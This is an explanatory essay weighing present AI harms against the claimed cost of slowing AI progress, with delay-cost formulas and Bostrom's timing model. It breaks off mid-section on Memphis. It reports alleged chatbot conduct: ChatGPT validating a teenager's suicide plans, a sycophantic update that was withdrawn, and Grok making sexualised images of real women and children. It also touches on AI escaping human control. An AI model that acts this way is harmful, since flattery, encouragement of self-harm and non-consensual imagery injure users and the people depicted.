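# The supposed tradeoff between present AI harms and long-term AI progress

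## What the tradeoff claim says and where it comes from

Artificial intelligence (AI) already harms some people and places, through what the systems do and through the way companies build them. The tradeoff claim, made by some of AI's supporters, is that the world should put up with these harms for now because reducing them would slow AI progress. Slower progress, they argue, would deprive people of much larger benefits later, such as cures for diseases that now kill millions. Critics call this a false tradeoff because they think that much of the damage brings no benefit, or that other kinds of AI could deliver the benefits with far less harm.

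Karen Hao, a journalist who has covered AI since 2018, is one of those critics. In 2025 she published *Empire of AI*, a history of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In a Scientific American interview that year, *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, she asked how long people would keep living with "the actual harms" while waiting for a "speculative possibility" that everything will turn out well. She does not object to AI as such, and she gave AlphaFold as an example of what to build instead. AlphaFold, made by Google's AI company DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. Its developers won a Nobel Prize in 2024, and Hao pointed out that they had trained it on a fairly small number of chips.

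Speaking to The Intercept (2026), she compared "AI" to the word "transportation", which covers everything from a bicycle to a rocket. In her view, companies advertise the benefits of the bicycle while building the rocket. She also said that changing what engineers design could bring the benefits of AI "without any of the costs". That is probably more than any technology can offer, since AlphaFold runs on chips and electricity too. Her argument needs only the weaker claim that some kinds of AI bring comparable benefits with much less harm.

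### Kinds of AI and kinds of harm

Hao's bicycles are specialised, or narrow, AI systems, which do one task or serve one field. AlphaFold is the standard example. John Jumper, who led its development, told Science Friday that it was "not exactly like a chatbot", because DeepMind had trained it only to predict protein structures. Her rockets are general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which handle many kinds of task. Frontier models are the most capable of these at any given time. Generative AI is any AI that produces text, images, video or code, whether it is specialised or general-purpose. A program that draws a picture from a written description is generative, and ChatGPT is both generative and general-purpose.

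OpenAI's stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Definitions differ, sometimes within one company. Hao told The Intercept that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describes AGI to consumers as an amazing digital assistant and to Congress as something that will cure cancer. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly defined it as a system that could generate $100 billion in revenue.

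The present harms are a mixed lot. Several come from building and running the systems:

- Data centres need so much electricity that utilities have kept coal plants open past their planned retirement, which adds to greenhouse gases and to local air pollution.
- Cooling them takes fresh water, often drinking water, and Hao cites a Bloomberg investigation which found that two thirds of these data centres are going into places already short of it.
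- Workers in Kenya and elsewhere label data and sort through hateful text for the companies' contractors, for little money and sometimes at the price of psychological trauma.
- Developers train models on writers' and artists' work without permission or payment (The Intercept is itself suing OpenAI over this).

Other harms come from how AI is used. In a 2024 Scientific American opinion essay, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender list harms including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and employers laying people off and then rehiring them at lower pay to correct a machine's output. Since then, families have sued over suicides that followed long use of ChatGPT.

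The size of each harm is a separate question, and critics have made mistakes about it. Hao's book originally stated that a proposed Google data centre in Cerrillos, Chile, would use more than a thousand times as much water as the local community. Andy Masley, who runs the group Effective Altruism DC, questioned her water figures, and Hao found that a government document had labelled cubic metres as litres. She corrected the claim to say that the data centre could use more water than the town's population. That is still a lot of water for one building, but the difference matters to anyone weighing harms against benefits.

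### Who makes the claim

The bluntest version comes from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that letting people die by preventing the AI that could have saved them was a form of murder. He listed car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war among the causes of death that AI could fix. Fortune (2023) responded the next day by asking whether anyone was seriously calling for a deceleration of AI in science and medicine. The question is fair, because Andreessen writes as if AI were a single thing with a single speed, so that a rule against deepfakes and a ban on cancer research would both count as slowing it down.

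But he does not really offer a trade. He opens the manifesto with a section called "Lies", which includes the ideas that technology takes jobs and ruins the environment. Someone who thinks the harms are mostly imaginary has little to weigh against the benefits. In 2025, the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini described the same outlook as one extreme of the debate. He wrote that people at this extreme believe nothing bad has happened because of these models and that the models will make everyone rich and solve medicine, so the faster the better. He attributed this view to many people in the industry, especially the venture capitalists who fund it.

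The concession that AI does harm turns up more often in ordinary conversation. The AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, a blog critical of AI, describes people admitting that AI is bad for the environment and then adding that it is curing diseases. The blog traces this defence largely to press coverage of AlphaFold. People who defend AI in general cite AlphaFold to show that the whole enterprise is worth the harm, while Hao cites it to show that most of the harm was avoidable. Hassabis and Manyika (2026), two senior figures at Google, credit AlphaFold with solving a 50-year-old problem in biology and take it as a sign of what AI can do for science at large. We can't tell from AlphaFold's success alone whether the next such advance will need a chatbot.

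Kelsey Piper, a more careful writer, described what people lose when a technology arrives later than it could have. In an essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence, she noted that about 150,000 people die every day, nearly all of them from causes that sufficiently advanced medicine could prevent. Tens of thousands of top researchers work on biomedical problems. If AI could do their work, she argued, the world might have the equivalent of hundreds of millions of such researchers, and a cure for cancer that would otherwise have come in 2200 might come within years. Piper still wants AI development to go more slowly, for a reason tied to the 2023 quarrel described below.

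### The four premises

Spelled out, the tradeoff claim needs four premises.

1. The benefit premise: advanced AI will bring very large benefits.
2. The delay premise: reducing present harms slows the arrival of advanced AI.
3. The no-substitute premise: no less harmful route brings comparable benefits.
4. The weighing premise: the later gains justify the present losses.

The argument fails if any one of its premises fails, and a premise may hold for one harm and fail for another. Some invented numbers show how the premises work together. Suppose that advanced AI would one day prevent one in a hundred of Piper's 150,000 deaths a day, or 1,500 a day. A safeguard that postponed this AI by a month would lead to about 45,000 more deaths, an enormous loss to accept for, say, a cleaner power supply. A safeguard that caused no delay would lead to none, however great the AI's benefits. If specialised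 systems could prevent half of those 45,000 deaths in the meantime, the month's delay would lead to about 22,500. The length of the delay and the quality of the alternatives therefore matter just as much as the size of the benefits, but people who make the claim tend to focus on the benefits.

Critics of the benefit premise doubt that AI will deliver what is promised. In their Scientific American essay, Hanna and Bender dismissed the idea that text generators could make up for shortages of teachers, doctors and legal aid, and wrote that large language models cannot reason at all. The claim about reasoning was contentious in 2024 and is very hard to defend now. According to Fortune, Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, went further and held that generative AI has no positive use. Hao's doubt is narrower. She accepts that some AI is useful but objects to the concept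 of AGI, which she said is not "scientifically grounded" in Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push* (2026). In both of her other interviews she relied on a 2025 survey in which, by her account, about 75 percent of AI researchers did not think the field was on the path to AGI. General-purpose models have improved a great deal since then, so the survey is weak evidence today. In any case, a system can bring large benefits without meeting anyone's definition of AGI.

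The delay premise is more vulnerable, because many of the remedies that critics propose have no obvious connection with the speed of research. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, March 2023) asked regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. (*Stochastic Parrots* was their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models.) Hao met a data worker named Winnie who waited months for a task to appear and then worked 22 hours straight to feed her children. It is hard to see how a steadier schedule for Winnie would delay a cure for any disease. If it would not, the harm to her is separable, meaning that companies or governments can reduce it without giving up the benefit that supposedly depends on it. Other harms look less separable. A defender of the tradeoff claim can reasonably point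 out that a data centre that has to wait for clean electricity opens later than one that burns gas on site, as the supercomputer Colossus in Memphis does with its 35 turbines.

Hao mainly disputes the no-substitute premise, citing AlphaFold as evidence against it. She told The Intercept that the present build-out of data centres is "not technically necessary". *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026) reports a similar view from Gebru, a computer scientist and the founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, that AI data centres aren't really necessary. Training a frontier model requires a very large data centre, so these claims are true only if the benefits worth having do not require frontier models, which the other side denies. The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with limited resources, reposted Piper's essay, and one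 commenter there answered a similar suggestion by saying that many of the best things people hope for do require AGI or something beyond it.

The weighing premise raises a moral question as well as a factual one. Hao contrasts a "tiny possibility on the far-off horizon" with current damage that she regards as irreversible, and adds that the data workers receive none of the value they create. A person could accept the other three premises and still think it wrong to harm Winnie so that someone else can have medicine.

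Each side has a theory about the other's motives. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the industry's power, argues that the tradeoff claim serves the interests of the companies that make it. An essay in City Journal, a magazine unsympathetic to Hao, calls her account the "AI extractivist narrative" and describes it as a form of the old suspicion of all wealthy industrialists. Either theory may be right, but motives don't affect whether the four premises are true.

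### How it differs from the quarrel of 2023

People often confuse this dispute with an older one about which dangers of AI deserve attention. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers, including Gebru and colleagues, objected that the letter focused on speculative risks and overlooked harms the industry was already causing.

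*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes the two camps as the public came to see them, while warning that both pictures are stereotypes. The "ethics" camp cares about bias, inequality, the treatment of workers and the environment, and sees these as social problems that technology amplifies. The "alignment" camp cares about AI escaping human control and possibly causing human extinction, which it sees as an unsolved technical problem. According to the paper, the camps differ most in how likely they think such an escape is. They also tend to differ in values, with the ethics camp giving priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens and the alignment camp trying to protect the greatest number, including future generations. The dispute has continued, and in CECE's *Stop Worrying About AI Doomsday. Worry About This* (2026), a podcast episode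 from a research centre at American University, Hanna urged listeners to look at hidden labour and environmental harm.

In that quarrel, camps concerned with different kinds of risk compete for the attention of regulators and funders. The tradeoff claim instead sets harms against benefits, and both camps have reason to oppose it, since each wants the industry to accept limits. Bristow and colleagues found that the camps support many of the same policies, and that both think technology companies usually fail to take ethics seriously. Andreessen makes no distinction between them. His list of the names under which the enemy operates begins with "existential risk" and includes "tech ethics" further down.

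People in both camps reject the tradeoff claim, though for different reasons. Gebru and Hanna reject it because they think the harms are real and the promises inflated. On the catastrophe side, Piper grants that people will die because of delay, but she still favours it because she thinks humanity might never recover from a mistake with advanced AI. She disagrees about how to weigh the two sides, and the risk she weighs against progress is a future one. Others who share her fear also deny that the benefits depend on the race. One commenter on her essay argued that medicine and robotics mostly do not look like large language models, so caution about those models need not delay either field. Another wrote that curing cancer does not require AGI. Tristan Harris, who has likened AI development to boarding an airplane that many of its engineers think might crash, co-hosts a podcast from the Center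 for Humane Technology. A speaker on the podcast whose father had died of cancer questioned whether putting capital into a race to superintelligence was the best way to save people like him.

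## The case for accepting present harms to speed up progress

The case for speeding up AI progress rests on what people lose while they wait for it. Piper wrote her essay after Josh Cason objected on Twitter to calls for a moratorium on AI, pointing out that some terminally ill people will not live until Christmas. She took his objection seriously, and her own grandparents were in their nineties. She thought that speeding up advanced AI might be their best chance of living more than a few more years.

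Neither she nor the other writers discussed here make the full tradeoff claim, including the part about present harms, but their texts contain the material for its strongest form. This is that the status quo also has victims, and that people who die because a cure came late are as real as those whom AI harms today, even if nobody can name them.

### How faster AI would save lives

*Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, gives the most detailed account. Amodei once worked in biology and neuroscience and now runs Anthropic, which makes Claude. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, with millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed. It would do a biologist's whole job, including choosing experiments, directing lab robots and inventing new ways to measure things.

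Amodei's argument depends on the claim that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of all progress in biology, and that a larger number of talented researchers would make many more of them. One of his examples is the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which derives from a part of the bacterial immune system. Biologists had known about that part since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could be used for gene editing in general. If hundreds of such discoveries can be made by connecting known facts, more minds will find them faster. Amodei guesses ten times faster, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of biology into 5 to 10. He thinks this could cut cancer deaths by 95 percent or more and double the human lifespan to about 150.

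Amodei doesn't expect a century of progress in a single year, because cells take time to grow and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. He is less worried about clinical trials, because he argues that much of their slowness comes from testing drugs that barely work, and detecting a small effect takes many patients. The mRNA vaccines against COVID worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months, though he thinks it should have taken about two. He says himself that all of this is guesswork. CRISPR is also an example picked after the fact, and nobody keeps a list of the discoveries that brilliant people tried to hurry and couldn't. But the benefits would still be enormous even if he were wrong by a wide margin.

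Andreessen cites civilian nuclear power as a precedent. He says the Precautionary Principle, roughly the idea that people should hold back a technology until they know it is safe, prevented the large-scale use of nuclear power. He calls that perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. It is a good example for his side because the people who would have breathed cleaner air never knew what they had missed. Amodei, who is far more worried about AI than Andreessen, also lists nuclear power among the technologies that regulation or misplaced fear has held back.

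Andreessen also responds to the suspicion that speed mainly benefits the companies. He cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 percent of the economic value it produces, while the rest goes to society. If the same were true of AI, a delay would cost the public about fifty times as much as it would cost the industry. But the figure is for technology in general, and it doesn't measure how the other 98 percent is divided among the public.

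In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, is more like risky surgery for a fatal disease than like Russian roulette, the comparison often made by people who fear AI. A healthy person would be foolish to play Russian roulette, but someone with severe heart disease may be wise to accept a dangerous operation. Bostrom compares humanity to the patient because, by his count, 170,000 people already die every day.

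### The price of a delay

The cost of delay is the product of four numbers:

expected deaths = D × t × s × p

Here D is the number of people who die each day, t is the number of days by which AI's medical benefits arrive late, s is the share of those deaths that AI could prevent, and p is the probability that it does. Take Piper's 150,000 deaths a day, a delay of one week, a share of one half and a probability of one in ten:

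150,000 × 7 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 52,500

Only the first of these inputs is based on a count. The others are illustrative, and changing them can greatly change the result. If AI could prevent only 1 percent of deaths, the estimate for the week falls to 1,050 deaths. If it could prevent 90 percent and had an even chance of doing so, the estimate rises to 472,500. Replacing Piper's death toll with Bostrom's has a much smaller effect, raising the original estimate only to 59,500.

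Multiplying by the full seven days is correct because a week's delay makes every stage of the medicine's introduction happen a week late. The total loss is one week of the medicine at full effect, even though no medicine reaches everybody on the day of its discovery.

With the same inputs, each day of delay leads to 7,500 deaths, or about 310 an hour. A safeguard that saved 1,000 people from present harms would therefore cause more deaths than it prevented if it delayed AI's medical benefits by more than three hours and twelve minutes. Even someone who cares a great deal about present harms can find this troubling.

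The formula counts equally against companies, however. It implies that a company that put off medical research for a day to sell a video generator would be responsible for 7,500 deaths. Anyone who uses the formula against a labour law should also use it against the video generator.

The formula estimates the loss from a delay, but it can't be used to show that a particular remedy causes one. If the remedy causes no delay, t is zero and so is the loss. Someone who calculates the deaths from a delay and then blames a proposed rule for them hasn't shown that the rule would cause the delay.

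Even a real pause in AI research could delay medical progress by less than the length of the pause. Bostrom points out that chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, so that AI would advance suddenly once it ended. He counts this as a danger, because a sudden advance is harder to control, but it would also recover some of the lost time. The delay also depends on hospitals and laboratories. If they aren't ready to test what AI proposes, losing a week of AI research may delay treatments by less than a week.

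The share of deaths that AI prevents also depends on whether cures reach patients, which is partly a matter of politics. Amodei is less confident about this than about the science. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, and only with a huge effort by governments, charities and the AI companies. He writes that it would be a "terrible moral failure" if AI made rich countries healthier and richer but did little for poor ones.

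Finally, the formula counts only deaths. It leaves out harms such as a wrongful arrest or the trauma of a worker who sorts through violent text all day. It also leaves out relief from depression and poverty, which Amodei expects AI to bring, and it treats the death of a child and the death of a 95-year-old as equal losses. Correcting these omissions could move the result either way.

### When haste is dangerous

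In its reply to Andreessen, Fortune also asked about the lives that AI could just as theoretically end. Those lives belong in the calculation too:

net expected deaths from a delay = (D × t × s × p) − (N × R)

N is the number of people an AI disaster would kill, and R is how much the delay lowers its probability. Suppose the disaster would kill all eight billion people alive, and an extra week of safety work lowers its probability by one in a million. The week then saves 8,000 expected lives and loses 52,500, for a net loss of 44,500. If the week instead lowers the probability by one in 100,000, it saves 80,000 expected lives, for a net gain of 27,500. The delay breaks even at a reduction of about one in 152,000.

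Nobody can measure the risk of extinction that finely. Two people could agree on every medical input and still disagree about whether the delay would save lives overall, because one of them thinks the risk from AI is slightly higher. The case for waiting is much weaker for smaller disasters. If the worst AI could do was help somebody start a pandemic that killed a million people, the same one-week delay would have to cut the risk of that pandemic by more than five percentage points to be worthwhile.

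This extra term doesn't strengthen the case for every safeguard. Testing a model before its release might reduce both present harms and the risk of a disaster. Cleaner electricity for a data centre doesn't reduce the risk of a disaster, so the illness and warming it prevents must alone justify any delay it causes.

Bostrom has worked on this problem for more than twenty years, and his answer depends on whose lives count. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considered everyone who might ever live. If people could one day settle the nearby galaxies, with ten billion living around each star, he estimated that every second of delay in getting there would lose the chance of more than ten trillion human lives. He still concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny part of the future,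 while extinction loses all of it. Lowering the risk of extinction or permanent ruin by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years (1 percent of a billion).

In the same paper he noted that the answer changes if our duties are mainly to people who exist now, or who will exist whatever we do. They could die of old age while everyone else waits for AI to become safe. His 2026 paper works out the answer for people who are alive today. Without superintelligence, he assumes, they have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine might keep everyone as unlikely to die as a healthy 20-year-old is now, which would give an average of about 1,400 years. If launching it at once carries a probability x of killing everyone, the launch raises life expectancy whenever

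(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below 97 percent. The threshold is this high almost entirely because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

The choice between launching now and never launching is artificial, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but more people die before it comes. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give the best waiting times, and some of them are shown here:

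| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now: 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The top row looks so reckless because there is little point in waiting for safety research that barely works. The results are also sensitive to assumptions unrelated to AI. If people value each future year of life 3 percent less than the year before it, the advice for a 50 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year changes from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

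One simplification in Bostrom's model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. To arrive at an average of 40 remaining years, he assumes that 2.5 percent of people die every year, starting now. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to less than 0.8 percent of the world's population a year, because most people alive today are decades from dying. If safety research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, launching immediately is best under his formula when the risk is below about 19 percent. With today's actual death rate, that threshold falls to about 6 percent.

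His more elaborate models lead to more cautious advice. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system instead of guessing about it. So he suggests moving quickly until then and being ready to pause before putting the system to wide use, often for months or a few years. He also finds that safety tests improve the expected outcome, even when every day of waiting counts as a loss, provided that whoever is in charge acts on the results.

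Bostrom also argues that a policy that gives priority to the worst off should favour an earlier launch, because old, sick and poor people have the least to lose from haste and the most to gain from a cure. This is awkward for critics who speak on behalf of these people, since they usually want the AI industry to slow down. But his argument assumes that the cure would reach the people who need it, and Amodei is less certain of that than of the cure itself.

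Readers of the online version raised other objections. One pointed out that, by Bostrom's reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Another said that he had ignored outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. A third observed that counting only people's own years of life leaves out their desire for their children to flourish and the world to continue. Bostrom answered that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct and doesn't endorse it all things considered. He was examining one part of a complicated moral question. The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström nevertheless read the paper as mostly a case for rushing ahead, a position he finds abhorrent.

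### Three conclusions that people run together

People cite the cost of delay to support at least three recommendations: not pausing AI, not regulating it, and not spending effort on its present harms. Someone can accept any one of these and reject the others.

The argument is most relevant to a pause, since a pause is meant to cause a delay. Andreessen opposes any slowing. Piper and Amodei, two of the people who have described AI's benefits most vividly, think some delay is justified. Piper favours going more slowly in spite of the deaths. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still says that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Yet he calls on the industry to improve models' capabilities more slowly, so that work on the risks can keep up.

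Bostrom leans towards developing AI quickly, at least until AGI exists, but says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He also worries that a pause that came too early might use up the public's patience before it could do any good. A pause might also push the work into military programmes or less careful countries, or become a permanent ban.

Regulating AI is different from slowing it down, because a rule can govern how companies build or use AI without stopping them. A 404 Media headline reported that Andreessen had called AI *regulation* a form of murder, but his sentence was about deceleration. The headline roughly reflects his attitude, since his list of enemy ideas also includes "trust and safety" and "risk management", but by his argument a rule causes deaths only if it slows AI down. Amodei says that Anthropic has long argued for "well-considered regulation".

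Bostrom comes closer than the others to the tradeoff claim. He mentions taxes on data centres and laws that make it harder to lay off workers, two policies that people might support because of present harms. He writes that such measures would probably slow AI a little, and that it would be useful to know whether that is good or bad when judging them. This is reasonable, but he doesn't estimate how much they would slow AI or say that the effect on speed should outweigh everything else. Elsewhere he warns that a campaign for a pause could produce badly designed rules, which would hold up useful applications without reducing any serious risk. A supporter of regulation could share that worry and try to write better rules.

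None of these writers argues that people should leave present harms alone because fixing them would take too long. Andreessen mostly denies that the harms exist. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, comes closest to the argument. He has said he would rather bet on AI to solve the climate problem than hold AI back because of its energy use. Amodei gives a reason to do the reverse. He argues that powerful market forces will bring many of AI's benefits anyway, while the risks depend much more on what people choose to do, so he and his company talk mainly about the risks. He mainly means future dangers, but the same reasoning applies to many present harms, because investors already pay for faster AI while far fewer people pay to prevent harms such as wrongful arrests.

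Anyone who argues for accepting a present harm because delaying AI progress would also do harm has to show that fixing the present harm would use up something the research needs, such as chips, electricity or engineers' time. Sometimes it would, as when a data centre has to wait for clean electricity. But a police force can stop arresting people on the strength of a facial-recognition match alone without taking chips or biologists away from research, so the change would not delay a cure for cancer.

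## What it costs to reduce present harms

How much a remedy takes away from research depends partly on how well a company already uses its people and money. Suppose an AI company has 100 engineers, and ten of them are building a tool that nobody will use. The company can move those ten to safety testing without delaying its next model. Once all 100 are doing useful work, the company has to take an engineer off the model for each tester it adds.

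Economists would say that the company has then reached its frontier, the set of combinations of speed and safety where more of one means less of the other. A company that hasn't reached its frontier can improve its speed, its safety, or both without making either worse.

A company can be very efficient at turning money into models and still fall short of the frontier because it misses easy ways of doing less harm. Fierce competition has probably removed most waste that lowers companies' own profits, since any company that kept wasting effort in this way would have lost the race. But if a company's generator makes a neighbour ill, the neighbour pays the doctor, and nobody at the company has much reason to look for a cheap way to prevent the illness.

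A harm is separable to the extent that someone can reduce it without delaying or diminishing the benefit. The remedy may cost money, but that slows research only if the money would otherwise have paid for research. It may delay the release of a finished product while work on the next one continues. It may also reduce some capability, which matters only if the benefit needed that capability. For example, a chatbot that refuses to write ransom notes can still read medical papers.

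Hao proposes building other kinds of AI instead, such as AlphaFold. A more modest idea is that companies could have built much the same general-purpose products with less damage, which can be tested against four well-documented harms.

### Pay and trauma in data work

Hao's book describes workers in countries such as Kenya and Venezuela who label data or moderate content for around $1 to $2 an hour (Bellan, 2025, *Karen Hao on the Empire of AI*). Some of them had to look at child sexual abuse material. Hao told The Intercept that some data workers earn only a couple of dollars a day, which is possible even at those hourly rates if they wait as long for tasks as Winnie did.

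The obvious remedy for low pay is more pay. Suppose a company relies on 1,000 of these workers for 2,000 hours a year each, and raises their pay by $10 an hour:

1,000 × 2,000 × $10 = $20 million a year

Someone paid $2 an hour would then earn $12. In September 2025, Bellan reported that OpenAI expected to burn $115 billion in cash by 2029. That averages $23 billion a year over five years, and the raise would be less than 0.1% of that. The raise would be an even smaller share of OpenAI's total spending, because cash burn excludes spending covered by revenue.

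The staffing figures are illustrative, and a real company may use many more people. With 10,000 workers, the raise would cost $200 million a year, or just under 1 percent of the projected burn. Reaching 10 percent would take 115,000 workers.

Converting the smallest of these sums, the $20 million a year to raise the pay of OpenAI's data workers, into deaths from delayed research requires three assumptions: that OpenAI would take all the money from research, that its research would slow down in exact proportion, and that everyone else's would slow down with it. At $23 billion a year, $20 million covers about seven and a half hours of OpenAI's cash burn. At the illustrative rate used earlier, about 310 lives lost per hour of delay, the raise would then lead to more than 2,300 deaths a year. But Meta planned to spend up to $72 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 and Google expected up to $85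 billion of capital spending, and neither would have paused its work because OpenAI's data workers got a raise.

A better objection is that a company facing a sixfold increase in wages might move the work elsewhere or automate it, leaving the workers with nothing. This could well happen to some of them, which is a reason to design the raise carefully, but not a reason to think the raise would delay a cure.

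Better pay does not undo trauma, but a company could address it by limiting the hours anyone spends on the worst material and paying for counselling. Halving each person's exposure without reducing the total work would require another 1,000 people. At $12 an hour, they would cost $24 million a year, which is also small compared with the projected cash burn.

But someone still has to look at disturbing material, because developers need labelled examples of abuse to train the filters that recognise it. Some of the work that harms moderators therefore protects the people who use the product. Hao told Drilled that she would instead build small systems for particular tasks and train them on carefully chosen data that requires no such moderation. That doesn't help a company that wants to train a chatbot on much of the internet. The company could choose its data more carefully, but that takes time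 and leaves less to train on. Developers could thus raise moderators' pay with almost no effect on progress in general-purpose AI, but that progress probably does require exposing some people to disturbing material.

### Chatbots and vulnerable users

In August 2025 Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in a San Francisco court over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT validated and encouraged his plans and helped him carry them out, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), an announcement from the family's side. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's answer that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began years before he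 first used it.

Working out the drawbacks of the safeguards doesn't require settling what caused Adam's death. Carrier Management (2025) reported that the Raines asked the court to make OpenAI verify users' ages, refuse requests for methods of self-harm, and warn people about psychological dependence on the chatbot. A warning costs almost nothing. Refusals make the chatbot somewhat less capable, since a novelist or a worried parent may have good reason to ask about the same things. Age checks have the largest drawbacks of the three, because adults have to give up some privacy and some will leave. OpenAI would lose revenue, but none of these measures would take many chips away from research.

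The family also alleges that OpenAI's systems detected how serious Adam's conversations had become but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of his safety. If this is true, OpenAI had already paid for what is probably the difficult part, noticing that someone is in danger. Choosing a response isn't simple either, because ending the conversation might leave a desperate person with nobody to talk to, but OpenAI could offer a human counsellor instead. To use invented numbers again, 1,000 counsellors at $60,000 a year each would cost $60 million, about a quarter of one percent of the projected annual burn.

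The Raines' most serious charge is that OpenAI rushed out GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, in May 2024 to stay ahead in the AI race. They say the company knew that a chatbot that remembered people, imitated empathy and flattered them would endanger vulnerable users. Their lawyer told Fortune (2025) that the decision had raised OpenAI's valuation by hundreds of billions of dollars. One product launch can't explain all of that rise. Still, if the family is right about the motive, OpenAI used the time it saved to strengthen its market position. A few more weeks of testing would have delayed customers' access to a model that already existed, while researchers continued working on the next one.

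The industry's best answer is that the public finds faults that no laboratory test would. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it was, in its words, "overly supportive but disingenuous". The update had been out for only about a week (Lawdragon, 2026). It came out after Adam's death, so it can't have contributed to that, but the fault was much like the one his parents describe. The episode partly supports the industry, since the fault came to light quickly once people were using the model. It also shows that a company can undo this kind of mistake quickly.

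In a similar case, which a California court joined with others in February 2026, the plaintiffs say OpenAI's business strategy is to release products and learn from what happens, according to the Tech Justice Law Project. This strategy is troubling because some of the people the company learns from are children. A company could learn most of the same lessons by releasing a new model to adults first.

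OpenAI says it has since built industry-leading age-specific protections. But eight American states sued the company in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had coached children to harm themselves, according to a note at the end of Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). These are also allegations, but a safeguard can cost little and still not work well.

### Sexualised images of real people

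On 29 December 2025, the social network X added a feature that let users alter real photographs with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users could ask it to remove a woman's clothes or put her in a bikini. According to The Decoder, the flood of images began on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of the sample as sexualised, which suggests about three million in all. It judged that 101 probably showed children, which suggests about 23,000 in all, though with so few in the sample,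 chance alone could make that figure a fifth too high or too low. Both studies counted all sexualised images, not just those of real people undressed without their consent. Even if only one in ten were of that kind, Grok would have made hundreds of thousands of them in under two weeks.

X first responded on 9 January by limiting image generation to paying users, which lawmakers and victims called insulting and ineffective (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*). On 14 January, 16 days after the launch, X took the more serious step of announcing technical restrictions to stop Grok from undressing real people (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). But the separate Grok app reportedly continued to undress people (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*).

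One drawback of filtering images is that it limits what an image generator can do, though it doesn't affect whether AI can do science. A filter strict enough to be useful will sometimes block legitimate images, such as a swimwear shop's advertisement. People will also find ways around it, or run freely available image generators on their own computers, where X's restrictions have no effect.

The delay would also have been short. If xAI had held the feature back for two weeks of testing, people would have waited two weeks longer to edit photographs. The testing could have been simple. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) gives examples of requests, such as "put her in a bikini", that a tester might have tried in the first hour. AFP also reports that several countries banned Grok because of the images, and those bans surely lost xAI more users than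 a two-week delay would have.

### Gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

Pollution from xAI's gas turbines is a much harder case for the critics, because cleaner electricity really did take longer. xAI put Colossus, a supercomputer for training Grok, in an empty factory in South Memphis. Musk has said that building a data centre from scratch could have taken up to two years. In the factory it took 122 days, and doubling the computer's size took another 92, according to Energy Central's *Massive xAI Colossus supercomputer is now connected to new substation in Tennessee!*

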